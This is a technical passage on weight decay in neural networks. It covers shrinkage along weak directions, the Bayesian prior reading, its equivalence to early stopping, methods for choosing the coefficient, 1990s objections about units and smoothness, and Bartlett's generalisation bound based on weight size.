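The one-weight example at the start of the discussion of λ was the case h = 4. The formula is exact for a linear model, but for a network it holds only if the penalty moves the weights so little that they stay near the same minimum, where the error is roughly quadratic.

With λ = 1, the formula multiplies the thermometer model's weight component along the well-measured direction by 0.99995 and the component along the badly measured direction by 0.005. Weights of 11 and −9 therefore become about 1.05 and 0.95. The penalty shrinks the weights mainly in directions that the data determine poorly.

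For three directions with h = 100, 1 and 0.01, the factors h/(h + λ) at λ = 1 are 0.99, 0.5 and 0.01. Their sum, 1.5, is what MacKay (1992), in *Bayesian Interpolation*, calls the effective number of parameters. The data determine only about one and a half of the three weights, and the penalty determines the rest. Raising λ lowers the effective number continuously, whereas removing hidden units lowers the actual number of weights in jumps.

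The effective number matters because each weight that the data determine also absorbs some of the noise. Moody (1991), in *The Effective Number of Parameters*, showed that for mean squared error, the expected error on new data exceeds the expected training error by about 2σ²p/n, where p is the effective number, σ² is the noise variance and n is the number of examples. With σ² = 1 and 100 examples, the gap is 0.06 when p = 3 and 0.03 when p = 1.5. A smaller gap does not by itself mean a lower error on new data, because the penalty also raises the training error.

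### When shrinking helps

Shrinkage pulls the true part of each weight towards zero along with the noise. If the true value along some direction is u, the average squared miss after shrinking is

(λ²u² + σ²h)/(h + λ)²

The u² term is the squared bias, which grows with λ, and the σ² term is the variance, which falls. Hoerl and Kennard noticed that at λ = 0 the variance is already falling, at a rate of 2σ²/h², while the squared bias has zero slope. So some positive λ always gives a lower expected squared error than least squares. They proved that any positive λ below σ² divided by the largest u² does so.

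This theorem does not show which λ to use, because u is unknown. It also concerns the distance to the true weights, not the error of the predictions. In the thermometer model, λ = 1 does better than least squares unless the two true weights differ by more than about 20. A smaller difference seems a safe assumption for thermometers, though not a certain one.

### Krogh and Hertz on linear networks

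Krogh and Hertz brought this analysis to neural networks in 1991. They assumed that a "teacher" network of the same form, with weights u, produces the targets. They also assumed that new inputs vary equally in all directions, so a weight error of a given size increases the prediction error by the same amount whatever its direction.

Suppose first that there are fewer examples than weights and no noise. Then some directions in weight space have h = 0, meaning that the examples give no information about them, and many weight vectors fit the data perfectly. Without a penalty, training leaves the weight components in these directions at their starting values. With any positive λ, however small, these components decay to zero, so training ends at the smallest weight vector that fits the data. Krogh and Hertz state that this choice is the best one on average. This is because zero is the guess with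 the lowest expected squared error if the true component is as likely to be positive as negative.

With noise in the targets, they arrived at the same expression for the average squared miss as above. Setting its derivative with respect to λ to zero gives

λ = σ²/u²

The curvature h has dropped out. Hoerl and Kennard had the same optimum for each direction, but Krogh and Hertz went on to average over possible teachers, which gives a single best λ for all directions: the noise variance divided by the mean squared true weight. At this λ the average miss in each direction falls from σ²/h to σ²/(h + λ). Here are the figures for σ² = 1 and a mean squared true weight of 1, so that the best λ is 1:

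| curvature h | shrinkage factor | average squared miss, no penalty | average squared miss, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0099 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 100 | 0.99 |

Nearly all of the gain comes from the direction that the data constrain least. The penalty therefore helps most when there are about as many examples as weights, because the curvature in some directions is then barely above zero. It helps little when data are plentiful.

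### Non-linear networks and the NetTalk test

For a network with hidden layers, Krogh and Hertz could only expand the function around a set of weights that already fits. With p examples and W weights, where p is smaller than W, a perfect fit means solving p equations in W unknowns, so the solutions form a valley in the error surface with at least W − p dimensions. This valley is probably curved, and there may be other, separate valleys. With a small decay, training still ends at the smallest weight vector in whichever valley it has reached.

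They admitted that there is no general proof that choosing the smallest solution is the best strategy. They defended it as sensible "at least from a philosophical point of view", because the smallest solution is in a loose sense the least complex. The noise argument extends better to nonlinear networks, with the same best λ, but strictly only when the noise is small enough that the network is nearly linear in its weights over the range involved.

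They tested the idea on NetTalk, the task of pronouncing English text. The network had 7 × 26 inputs (seven letters, with 26 units for each), 40 hidden units and 26 outputs, about 8,400 weights in total. They trained it on 400 to 5,000 random words for 300 passes and tested it on 1,000 others. With λ = 0.00008, the squared error on the test words was clearly lower than without decay, and so was the lowest error reached at any point in training. The share of wrong sounds also fell, but proportionally less.

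Decay values of 0.00005 and 0.0001 gave basically the same curves, which suggests that the exact value may not matter much. But the two values differ only by a factor of two, and Krogh and Hertz did not compare them with the value their formula would give. The test shows that decay helped a real network, but not that it helped for the reasons in the linear theory.

### The penalty as a prior belief

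The ratio of noise to weight size also comes out of Bayes' rule, by which the probability of the weights given the data is proportional to the probability of the data given the weights times the prior, the probability assigned to the weights before seeing any data. Suppose that the noise on the targets is Gaussian (bell-shaped) with variance σ², and that the prior for each weight is Gaussian with mean zero and variance s². The negative logarithm of the product is, apart from a constant,

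(1/2σ²) Σₙ (y(xₙ) − tₙ)² + (1/2s²) Σᵢ wᵢ²

Multiplying by σ² does not move the minimum, and it turns the expression into the regularised error with

λ = σ²/s²

Training with the squared-weight penalty therefore searches for the most probable weights. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2 and we expect weights of about 1, λ should be 0.04. If that standard deviation doubles, λ should quadruple. When the error is summed over the examples, λ does not depend on their number, n. Each h grows with n, so the shrinkage fades as data accumulate. When the error is averaged instead, the same prior requires λ to fall as 1/n.

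Hoerl and Kennard already gave this Bayesian reading in 1970, and added that anyone who disliked treating the weights as random could think of the penalty as a limit on the length of the weight vector. The Bayesian reading makes explicit that using a single λ amounts to assuming that all the weights are independent and of similar size, which few people would believe about a network after thinking it over. This did not trouble MacKay, who regarded each prior as a hypothesis about the world and so thought one could try several and use the data to rank them.

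### Why stopping early does nearly the same thing

Training can also avoid overfitting by ending before E reaches its minimum. Start gradient descent at w = 0 in the same bowl. Each step multiplies the remaining distance to w* by 1 − ηh, so after τ steps the component along a direction with curvature h is

w = [1 − (1 − ηh)^τ] w*

Steep directions arrive almost at once, while flat ones have hardly left zero. For a very flat direction the factor is about ητh, and the penalty's factor h/(h + λ) is about h/λ. The two agree if

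λ = 1/(ητ)

As training goes on, the equivalent λ falls and the effective number of parameters rises. With η = 0.01 and τ = 100, the equivalent λ is 1:

| curvature h | factor from the penalty, λ = 1 | factor from stopping after 100 steps | λ that would give the stopping factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Early stopping therefore acts like a penalty whose coefficient is at full strength in the flat directions and close to zero in the steep ones. Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, confirmed the connection by working backwards from trained weights. They computed the gradient of E at those weights and looked for the penalty whose gradient would cancel it. In linear regression, this method recovered both a known λ and the quadratic penalty that theory predicts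 for early stopping.

Sjoberg and Ljung, in *Overtraining, Regularization, and Searching for Minimum with Application to Neural Networks*, described stopping training early and the penalty as having "more or less identical properties". They also warned about the usual recipe of stopping when the error on held-out data no longer falls. Using it extensively can lead to the unpenalised fit to the training and held-out data combined, which is what one was trying to avoid.

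For very small steps, the factor for early stopping is 1 − e^(−h/λ), at most 1.30 times the penalty's factor, so early stopping lets through at most 1.69 times as much noise variance (1.30 squared). Its bias is never larger, since e^(−h/λ) is always below λ/(h + λ). Its total error is therefore at most 1.69 times that of ridge regression. *Implicit vs. explicit regularization for high-dimensional gradient descent* (2025) attributes the 1.69 bound to Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani. It also finds that the penalty with the best λ can be nearly as efficient as any method, while early stopping at the best time cannot.

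Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) proved in *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression* that, under mild conditions on the data, gradient descent stopped at a time proportional to 1/λ is worse than ridge regression by at most a constant factor. For some problems it is better by a factor that grows as a power of the number of examples, even when ridge regression uses its best λ. Which method does better depends on the true weights. The penalty leaves a bias of λ/(h + λ) even in steep directions, where the curvature h is large, and this hurts if the true weights there are large. With early stopping, that bias shrinks exponentially with training time. If the true weights are of similar size in all directions, as the Gaussian prior assumes, the penalty does slightly better.

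In 1995 Bishop preferred the penalty to early stopping for networks, partly because the point where early stopping ends training depends on the random starting weights and the training algorithm. With enough data the choice hardly matters. In *Statistical Theory of Overtraining*, Amari, Murata and colleagues found that the gain from early stopping becomes small as the data set grows, even if one knows the best moment to stop.

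### Choosing λ

This theory doesn't give a usable λ, because nobody knows the noise variance or the true weights beforehand. Hoerl and Kennard advised plotting every weight against λ, which they called the ridge trace, and choosing by eye a value at which the weights had settled, the signs looked right and the error on the data had not risen unreasonably. This is impractical for a network with 8,400 weights. The usual method is to search for the λ with the lowest error on a set of held-out examples, called the validation set. This requires many training runs, and the held-out examples can't be used to fit the weights.

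Rögnvaldsson (1996), in *A Simple Method for Estimating the Weight Decay Parameter*, tried to estimate λ without a search. At the minimum of the regularised error, the gradients of E and the penalty term cancel, so λ equals the length of the gradient of E divided by the length of the penalty's gradient. The weights at that minimum are unknown until λ is chosen, so Rögnvaldsson measured both lengths at the early-stopping point. He compared the estimate with the λ that gave the lowest test error in each of 20 set-ups, which used a synthetic product of two inputs, sunspot counts, the flow of two Icelandic rivers and pressure in an engine.

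For the sunspots, the early-stopping shortcut took 45 minutes of computing and the full search about 100 hours, though he put the realistic speed-up at about 25 times. The correlation with the best λ was 0.74 for the search and 0.56 for the shortcut when he left out two set-ups that he judged to be outliers, and 0.53 and 0.34 with all 20 included. He called the shortcut essentially as good as the search, which is generous. By his own measure, the shortcut's squared error was 0.75 times that of always guessing the average. He also found that a fixed guess of about 0.002, for a penalty of λΣw² on half the mean squared error, worked surprisingly well on all of these problems.

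A second version of his estimate fitted λ by least squares over all the individual weights, much as Rudoler and colleagues do, but its correlation with the best λ was only 0.10. The ratio of the second estimate to the first is the cosine of the angle between the downhill direction of E and the weight vector. This cosine would be 1 at a minimum of the regularised error, but his averages imply something like 0.06 for the sunspot network with 8 hidden units. The early-stopped network was therefore far from a minimum of the regularised error for any λ, so in real networks early stopping may give similar predictions to the penalty without giving similar weights.

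MacKay's alternative needs no validation set. It chooses the prior variance s² and noise variance σ² that make the observed data most probable after averaging over all possible weights, a probability that he calls the evidence. A very large s² spreads the prior over so many functions that it gives little probability to any particular data set, and a very small one rules out functions that fit. At the best values

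s² = Σw²/γ and σ² = (sum of squared residuals)/(n − γ)

where γ is the effective number of parameters. One can guess λ, fit the weights, compute γ, update λ = σ²/s² and repeat. In the example with γ = 1.5, λ = 1 needs no further change if the squared weights sum to 1.5 and 100 examples leave squared residuals that sum to 98.5.

MacKay tried this on noisy data fitted with 60 fixed bell-shaped functions. The evidence favoured α = 1/s² = 2.5, with a range of 1.3 to 5.0, whereas the errors on two test sets, each more than twice the size of the training set, had much less distinct minima. In *On the Use of Evidence in Neural Networks*, Wolpert objected that the same plot showed essentially the same test error for any α across three orders of magnitude, so predicting well at 2.5 was an easy test.

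Wolpert also objected to the mathematics. MacKay gave every α equal prior probability and then fixed α at one value, but averaging over α exactly makes the all-zero weight vector the most probable one, whatever the data. Wolpert agreed that this result is silly and blamed the flat prior. The objection is weaker than it sounds, because the peak of a skewed distribution can lie far from most of its probability, as MacKay had pointed out in a related case. Wolpert's practical question is harder to dismiss. In *A Practical Bayesian Framework for Backpropagation Networks* (MacKay, 1992), the evidence for networks at first failed to track the test error on a robot-arm problem, and MacKay repaired the model while looking at the test set. Wolpert asked why one should not use held-out data to choose λ directly, if such data were to settle the matter anyway.

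## Smooth functions that need large weights: objections of the 1990s

The squared-weight penalty corresponds to a prior over a network's weights, and those weights depend on how its function is written. For example, a hidden unit can be written as tanh(vx) or as tanh(x/r), with r = 1/v. Both forms give the same curves, but a penalty on v² makes the unit flatter, whereas a penalty on r² pushes r towards zero and makes the unit steeper. Several critics in the 1990s argued from cases like this that small weights are not the same thing as a smooth function, and that some smooth functions need large weights.

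### The same function in other units

In a network, changing the units of the input can reverse the order in which the penalty ranks two functions. For example, the squared weights of the gentle curve 4 tanh(x) and the near-step tanh(4x) both sum to 17. If we record x in a unit ten times smaller, every x becomes ten times larger and the input weights shrink to match. The sums become 16.01 for the gentle curve and 1.16 for the step. In a unit ten times larger than the original, they are 116 and 1,601. The step's penalty is therefore about 14 times smaller than the gentle curve's in one unit and about 14 times larger in the other, although neither the curves nor the data have changed.

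Bishop objected that the penalty is inconsistent with a known property of networks, which is that the first-layer weights and biases can absorb a linear rescaling of the inputs, and the final-layer weights can absorb a rescaling of the outputs. The penalty will nonetheless "arbitrarily favour configurations with smaller weight values". He proposed separate coefficients for different groups of weights and biases, for instance one each for the first-layer weights, the first-layer biases and the second-layer weights.

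This works for changes of scale. If all inputs grow by a factor k, the first-layer weights shrink by k, and multiplying their coefficient by k² restores the old penalty. If the targets grow by a factor s, the data error and the penalty on the output weights both grow by s², so the coefficients of the other two groups must too. A single λ cannot make either adjustment, because changing it also changes the penalty on the other layer.

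Moving the zero of the input scale changes the hidden biases. A unit with input weight v that bends at the input x₀ has bias −vx₀, so switching from Celsius to kelvin subtracts 273v from the bias. In general, no positive coefficient on the hidden biases can compensate for this, so the penalty stays the same only if it excludes the hidden biases.

Standardising the inputs and targets fixes the units, but it does not determine how large the output weights should be compared with the input weights.

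### MacKay's robot arm

MacKay ran into the problem in an experiment with data from a simulated robot arm, which had two joints and segments of length 2.0 and 1.3. The inputs were the two joint angles, and the targets were the two coordinates of the hand, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.05 added to each coordinate. He used 200 examples for training and another 200 for testing.

He trained about 100 networks with between 6 and 20 tanh hidden units. A network with H hidden units had 5H + 2 weights and biases, so the networks had between 32 and 102 parameters, fitted to 400 target values. He computed the evidence for each trained network. If the model's assumptions were sound, networks with higher evidence should have predicted the test data better. With one λ for all the weights, the evidence predicted test error poorly.

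MacKay blamed the use of a single λ, which assumes that all weights are of similar size. In this network, input weights have units of inverse angle, output weights have units of length, and hidden biases have no units, so there is no reason for their typical sizes to match. He gave each of these three groups its own coefficient and chose all three by maximizing the evidence. In a network with many hidden units, the typical size of the input weights then determines how often the function wiggles, and that of the output weights determines how high the wiggles are.

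After this change the evidence and the test error agreed well. A higher evidence alone would have proved little, because the three coefficients can always be set equal, so adding them could not have lowered the best attainable evidence. The improved ranking is more informative, although the test set had guided the change. Thodberg's *Bayesian Backprop in Action* later applied the same framework, which adjusts the decay coefficients during training, to a spectroscopy problem at the Danish Meat Research Institute. There too the networks with the highest evidence generalised well.

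### The most probable weights and the most probable function

In *Bayesian Backpropagation Over I-O Functions Rather Than Weights*, Wolpert raised another objection to the Bayesian reading of the penalty. Minimising the regularised error finds the most probable weights, but people who train networks usually care about the function, and the most probable weights need not give the most probable function.

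His simplest example has one output, tanh(w·x), and inputs that each consist of a single 1 and otherwise zeros. Each weight w then fixes the output for one input, at tanh(w). Suppose the prior on w is proportional to exp(−αw²), which peaks at w = 0. Because tanh flattens out, all the weights above 3 give outputs between 0.995 and 1, so a lot of probability piles up in that narrow range of outputs. To find the most probable output we must divide the density of w by the slope of tanh, which means minimising

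αw² − 2 ln cosh(w)

With α = 0.2, one of the values Wolpert plotted, the corrected penalty has its minimum at w = ±5. So before any data are seen, the most probable weight gives an output of 0, while the most probable output is ±0.9999. Wolpert's correction pushes weights away from zero, whereas weight decay pulls them toward it.

The correction vanishes for models that are linear in their weights. It also has no effect if we average the predictions over all probable weights, as a strict Bayesian would, instead of picking a single best set. Wolpert's answer also depends on how we write the output, and if we record it as artanh(y), the peak returns to zero. I would therefore not read the example as a case for large weights, but it does make it hard to defend the penalty as a way to find the most probable function.

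Wolpert also found that his correction differs between layers. If a hidden unit's output weight is zero, its input weights can take any value without changing the function, but the same argument does not apply to the input weights. He concluded that a prior should also differ between layers, which agrees with MacKay's advice.

### A parabola from two tanh units

The most direct counterexample to "small weights mean smooth functions" is in Moody and Rögnvaldsson (1996), in *Smoothing Regularizers for Projective Basis Function Networks*. (A projective basis function is their name for a hidden unit that applies a fixed curve to a weighted sum of the inputs, as a tanh unit does.) The target is x², about as smooth as a function can be. Take two hidden units with opposite output weights:

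f(x) = c + u tanh(vx + b) − u tanh(vx − b)

Swapping x for −x leaves f unchanged, so its expansion around x = 0 has only even powers. Write T for tanh(b). At x = 0 the two units add up to 2uT, and c = −2uT brings f(0) to zero. The second derivative of tanh at b is −2T(1 − T²), and the chain rule multiplies it by v² for each unit. Therefore

f(x) = −2uv²T(1 − T²) x² + terms in v⁴u x⁴ and higher

For the first term to equal x², we need

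u = −1 / (2v²T(1 − T²))

(Moody and Rögnvaldsson's condition lacks the 2, which makes no difference to the argument.) Substituting this u turns the x⁴ term into a multiple of v²x⁴. To make the fit exact, v must go to 0, and u then grows as 1/v². Cutting v from 1 to 0.1 multiplies u by 100. The smallest possible |u| for a given v comes from b = 0.66, and the numbers for that bias are:

| v | u | squared weights, without biases | f(1), where x² = 1 |
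|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.30 | 5.4 | 0.72 |
| 0.5 | −5.20 | 54.5 | 0.92 |
| 0.1 | −130 | 33,750 | 0.997 |

The last network has by far the largest weights, yet between −1 and 1 it is almost exactly a parabola with a slope of at most 2. A strong squared-weight penalty rules it out and leaves the first network, which bends away from the target.

The example is less damaging than the table suggests. With b = 1.15 the x⁴ term cancels, and v = 0.5 then gives f(1) = 0.996 with a sum of squared weights of 108.5. Moderate weights are therefore enough for a good approximation, although an exact one still needs infinite weights.

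Width matters too. With Plaut and colleagues' trick of splitting a unit into copies, 1,300 copies of the pair in the last row, with every input and output weight 0.1 in size, compute the same function with squared weights that sum to 52. A straight line shows the effect more clearly. A single unit, tanh(vx)/v, approaches y = x only as its output weight, 1/v, goes to infinity. But n units with all weights equal to 1/√n give √n tanh(x/√n), which approaches x as n grows, while the squared weights always sum to 2. The need for large weights therefore comes partly from using narrow networks, as people did in the 1990s.

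### Penalties that multiply the two layers

Moody and Rögnvaldsson wanted a penalty on the roughness of the function that would be as cheap to compute as weight decay. They measured roughness of order m by a Tikhonov-type integral:

S = ∫ Ω(x) (dᵐf/dxᵐ)² dx

As in Tikhonov's penalty, orders 1 and 2 measure slope and curvature. Order 3 measures how quickly the curvature changes. The weighting function Ω picks out the region where the user wants f to be smooth. With D inputs, S consists of about Dᵐ integrals, so computing it at every step of training is impractical. They therefore looked for a simple upper bound on S, up to a constant factor.

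For one input, the m-th derivative of the network is the sum over the hidden units of uⱼvⱼᵐ times the m-th derivative of tanh. The square of a sum of N numbers is at most N times the sum of their squares, so

S ≤ N Σⱼ uⱼ²vⱼ²ᵐ Iⱼ

where Iⱼ is the weighted integral of the squared m-th derivative of tanh for unit j. What remains is to bound Iⱼ, and the answer depends on Ω.

If Ω covers only small neighbourhoods of the training points, Iⱼ can never exceed the largest value of the squared derivative, which is the same constant for every unit. This gives the local penalty, with ‖vⱼ‖ standing for the length of the unit's input weight vector when there are several inputs:

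Σⱼ uⱼ²‖vⱼ‖²ᵐ

If instead Ω covers a very wide region, each unit contributes only over the stretch of x where its curve bends, and the width of that stretch is proportional to 1/‖vⱼ‖. One factor of ‖vⱼ‖ cancels, and the result is the global penalty:

Σⱼ uⱼ²‖vⱼ‖²ᵐ⁻¹

The coefficient λ includes N and the other constants. Neither penalty contains the biases, so moving the zero of the input scale has no effect. Rescaling all the inputs equally multiplies every term by the same factor, which a change in λ can offset. These penalties therefore pass both tests that the squared-weight penalty fails.

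Moody and Rögnvaldsson tested how closely the penalties follow actual roughness, S, on 500 random networks with 10 inputs and 10 tanh units, estimating S for each network from 100,000 random input points. The global penalty correlated with S at 0.992 for order 1 and 0.998 for order 2, and the local penalty at 0.980 and 0.991. The sum of squared weights correlated with S at only 0.38 and 0.60. They called the idea that weight decay is a smoothness constraint "a misinterpretation".

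The comparison is unfair to weight decay. The random weights all came from the same distribution, so the sums of squares in the plots lie between about 3,000 and 5,000, while the order-1 roughness varies manyfold. Among networks of nearly equal total weight, how the weight is divided between the layers determines which is rougher, and the sum of squares does not measure that. Raising λ in training can shrink the weights by much larger factors, which also lowers the upper limit on the slope. The experiment shows that the sum of squares is a poor way to rank networks of similar total weight, but it does not test whether shrinking a network's weights makes it smoother.

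### Two experiments: a bump and a product

Moody and Rögnvaldsson then trained networks on two small problems, with and without the new penalties. For each method they tried values of λ across eight orders of magnitude, training 10 networks at each, and kept the value with the lowest average error. They then trained 100 new networks at that λ, each with fresh data and starting weights, and compared the methods in pairs with a rank test at the 95% level. They measured error against the noise-free target, both when choosing λ and when comparing methods. Users with real data don't have that target, so the results show how each penalty performs with a near-ideal λ.

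The first target was a bump, close to 1 between −5 and 5 and close to 0 outside:

t(x) = ½ tanh((x + 5)/2) − ½ tanh((x − 5)/2)

The training sets had 11, 21 or 41 points between −10 and 10, and the noise had a variance of 0.1, 0.5 or 1.0. Even the lowest noise was nearly as large as the variation in the target, and the highest was about 2.6 times as large. The networks had four hidden units. Six new penalties (local and global, orders 1 to 3) were each compared with ordinary weight decay at every combination of data size and noise level, for a total of 54 comparisons. The new penalties did better in 26, did worse in one and tied in the rest. All but one of the 26 were at the two higher noise levels.

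Most of that advantage disappeared when Moody and Rögnvaldsson left the biases out of the weight decay. The new penalties then won 6 of the 54 comparisons and lost 3. They explain this by saying that the bump needs biases of a very different size from its other weights. In the original units of x, the target is a network with u = ±0.5, v = 0.5 and biases of ±2.5, so the biases contribute 12.5 of the 13.5 in the sum of squares. But they also standardised the inputs, which raises v to about 2.9 and cuts the biases' share of the sum to roughly 40%. The mismatch remains after standardising but is smaller, so its size depends on the units, as in Bishop's objection.

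The second target was the product x₁x₂, with both inputs between −1 and 1. Since x₁x₂ = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)², a network can build it from two parabolas, and so from four tanh units. Moody and Rögnvaldsson used eight, with 20, 40 or 100 training points and noise of standard deviation 0.1, 0.2 or 0.5. The table gives the number of wins, ties and losses over the nine combinations of training-set size and noise level. The second column, which I calculated from the parabola example, gives the factor by which each penalty changes when v falls from 1 to 0.1 and the fit becomes nearly exact. For weight decay that factor is about 6,300.

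| penalty | change from v = 1 to v = 0.1 | against weight decay | against weight decay without biases |
|---|---|---|---|
| global, order 1 | × 1,000 | 2 won, 7 lost | 1 tied, 8 lost |
| local, order 1 | × 100 | 2 won, 5 tied, 2 lost | 5 tied, 4 lost |
| global, order 2 | × 10 | 8 won, 1 tied | 5 won, 4 tied |
| local, order 2 | × 1 | 9 won | 9 won |
| global, order 3 | × 0.1 | 9 won | 8 won, 1 tied |
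| local, order 3 | × 0.01 | 9 won | 8 won, 1 tied |

Weight decay still did worse this time when it left out the biases. The penalties of orders 2 and 3 won 35 of 36 comparisons with ordinary weight decay and 30 of 36 with the version without biases, and lost none. The penalties that are small for networks that approximate a parabola well did best, which supports the explanation that weight decay fails here because it ignores how the layers interact.

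That explanation fits the order-1 penalties less well. Judging by the second column, weight decay should have come last, but it beat the global order-1 penalty in seven cases out of nine. The networks probably never needed a near-exact parabola, because the data were noisy and a fit with v not far below 1 was good enough. Penalising slope is also a poor idea when the target is a product, because its slope varies everywhere. Moody and Rögnvaldsson did not expect a smoothing penalty to be best for every problem, and a curve with a known sharp threshold would presumably have produced different results.

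### How far separate coefficients answer the objection

Bishop and MacKay had already published their remedy, weight decay with a coefficient for each layer, when Moody and Rögnvaldsson ran these experiments. But Moody and Rögnvaldsson compared their penalties only with single-λ weight decay, with and without biases, so the results do not show that the remedy would have performed worse.

A penalty with separate coefficients, λ₁ for the input weights and λ₂ for the output weights, would certainly have done better on the parabola, because a small λ₂ penalizes large output weights only lightly. For the network with v = 0.1 and u = −130, the two layers contribute equally to the penalty when λ₂ is about 0.6 millionths of λ₁. This seemingly extreme ratio is equivalent to measuring x and y in other units, and a method that picks the coefficients from the data could find it.

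Searching for several penalty coefficients at once takes a lot of computation. Moody and Rögnvaldsson's grid had 17 values of λ, so the same grid for three coefficients would have 4,913 combinations. MacKay's evidence method avoids the search by re-estimating the coefficients during training, which is the main practical argument for using it with separate coefficients.

Even with separate coefficients, the ratio of λ₁ to λ₂ is the same for every hidden unit. A function that curves gently in one region and jumps in another needs some units with small v and large u and others with large v and modest u, and no single ratio suits both. The product form has an advantage here, because each unit's own two weights determine its penalty.

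The original objection still applies to the product form, because it is also a function of the weights. The units 100 tanh(x) and −100 tanh(x) cancel, so together they have zero roughness, yet each adds 10,000 to either penalty. Splitting a unit into n copies divides its contribution by n, so at a fixed λ, Moody and Rögnvaldsson's penalties can be made arbitrarily small in a wide enough network without making the function any smoother. Splitting can't reduce the sum of squared weights below twice the sum of |uv|, because the sum of |uv| stays the same.

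## Weight size as a limit on what a network can fit, 1996 to 2026

Splitting a hidden unit into a thousand copies adds thousands of weights to a network but leaves its function unchanged, so the number of weights is a poor guide to how easily a network overfits. In the mid-1990s, the standard bounds on generalisation error still grew with that number. In 1996 Bartlett, in *For valid generalization, the size of the weights is more important*, proved a bound that depends on the size of the weights instead. His argument is about how many different sets of labels a network can fit, and it does not require the function to be smooth.

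### Fitting labels with room to spare

Suppose a network sorts inputs into two classes, labelled +1 and −1, and predicts the class by the sign of its output. The older theory measured a family of networks by its VC dimension (after Vapnik and Chervonenkis), the largest number of points to which networks in the family can give every possible combination of labels. For multilayer networks, the known bounds on this dimension grew at least in proportion to the number of weights, so under the theory a network needed more training examples than weights. In practice, networks often predicted well with far fewer examples.

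The VC dimension depends only on the sign of the output, but training also pushes the output towards +1 or −1. The margin on an example is the output y times the correct label t, so a large margin means that the output is far on the correct side of zero. A low squared error guarantees large margins on most examples. If the mean of (y − t)² over the training data is 0.05, at most a fifth of the examples can have a margin below 0.5, because each of those has a squared error above 0.25.

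The fat-shattering dimension is a version of the VC dimension that requires a margin. Each point in a set has a reference level, chosen before the points are labelled. A class of networks shatters the set at scale γ if, for every way of labelling the points +1 or −1, some network in the class gives an output at least γ above the level at each +1 point and at least γ below it at each −1 point. The dimension at scale γ is the size of the largest set that the class can shatter with some choice of levels.

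A limit on slope keeps this dimension small only when there are few inputs. Suppose the functions have one input between 0 and 1 and their slope never exceeds 6.3, the steepest slope of the sine in the polynomial example. At scale 0.5, neighbouring points must be at least 1/6.3 apart, so the dimension is 7. With ten inputs, a grid of 7 points along each axis satisfies the same spacing, so the dimension is at least 7¹⁰, or about 282 million. Smoothness alone therefore does little to prevent a network with many inputs from fitting arbitrary labels.

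### Bartlett's theorem

The theorem covers networks of S-shaped units with one output. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of m training examples, every network in the class satisfies

error rate on new data ≤ (share of training examples with margin below γ) + √[(2/m)(d ln(50em/d) log₂(1250m) + ln(4/δ))]

where d is the fat-shattering dimension at scale γ/16. Now suppose that the absolute values of the weights into each unit sum to at most A, and that every input lies between −B and B. For a network with ℓ layers of weights, d is then at most, apart from logarithmic factors,

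B²(cA)^(ℓ(ℓ+1)) / γ^(2ℓ)

with c a constant. With one hidden layer, this is proportional to B²A⁶/γ⁴. The number of inputs enters only through a logarithm, and the number of hidden units does not appear at all.

The proof first replaces the infinitely many networks with a finite list of functions. Bartlett clips every output to the range from −γ to γ and chooses the list so that every clipped network is within γ/2 of some function on it at all the points considered. The proof then introduces a second sample of m examples and swaps examples between the two samples at random. The chance that a given function on the list does much better on one sample than on the other falls exponentially with m. With N functions on the list, the chance that any of them does so is at most N times as large, so the gap between the samples is at most about √(ln N/m). An earlier result bounds ln N by d times two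 logarithmic factors, which gives the expression under the square root.

He uses the size of the weights to bound d. Consider a unit that adds up the outputs of many hidden units, each between −1 and 1, with weights whose absolute values sum to A. This sum can be approximated by picking k hidden units at random, with probabilities proportional to the sizes of their weights, multiplying each pick's output by A and by the sign of its weight, and averaging the results. On average this equals the exact sum, and the typical error is at most A/√k. With A = 5 and k = 100, the typical error is at most 0.5, whether the network has a thousand hidden units or a billion. A list of approximations built from small selections of hidden units therefore covers networks of any width. For a deeper network, he repeats the argument for each layer. Each layer can magnify errors from the layer below by a factor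 of A, so lower layers need finer approximations, and the bound on d includes higher powers of A.

Bartlett also remarks that a network with small weights operates in the "linear part" of the sigmoid and behaves like a linear network, which is close to Bishop's argument about the near-linear range. But he makes the remark about a version of the result that limits only the weights beyond the first layer, and in which d grows in proportion to the number of inputs, as it does for a linear model. The first-layer weights can be any size, so a hidden unit could be tanh(1000x), which is nearly a step. Such a network has a capacity like that of a linear model, but its function may be far from a straight line.

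### What the theorem supports

Bartlett pointed out that one can make the bound hold for all values of A at once. Choosing the network with the lowest bound then means minimising a training-error term plus a penalty that grows with A. He took this as support for weight decay and early stopping. The journal version, *The sample complexity of pattern classification with neural networks* (Bartlett, 1998), has the same message in its subtitle.

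This supports keeping weights small in general, rather than the squared-weight penalty in particular, because that penalty does not directly control A, the sum of the absolute weights into a unit. A unit with 10,000 incoming weights of 0.01 and a unit with a single incoming weight of 1 both have squared weights that sum to 1, but their absolute weights sum to 100 and 1 respectively. With one hidden layer, the bound on d grows as the sixth power of the sum of absolute weights.

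The bound also loosens quickly with depth. Doubling A multiplies the bound on d by 64 for two layers of weights, by 4,096 for three and by about a billion for five. Even when d is only 100, the added term takes about 300,000 examples to fall below one half, the error rate of guessing. The theorem therefore suggests that weight size could matter, but it gives no useful guarantee for a typical network.

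### Large networks without a penalty

*Overfitting in Neural Nets* (Caruana, Lawrence and Giles, 2000) repeated the usual demonstration of polynomial overfitting and added neural networks for comparison. The data were 21 points from y = sin(x/3) with noise of up to 0.25 either way. A polynomial of order 20 fitted the points well but interpolated badly. Networks with 2, 10 and 50 hidden units (7, 31 and 151 weights) all gave good fits after 100,000 updates without any penalty.

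They then trained networks with 2 to 800 hidden units, and up to about 100,000 weights, on seven tasks that included NetTalk, a robot arm and steering a car. Each training set had only 100 to 1,000 examples. The largest networks did no worse than smaller ones on four tasks, and on the other three they did worse by so little that it took many trials to detect. Networks that were slightly too small performed worse than networks that were far too large.

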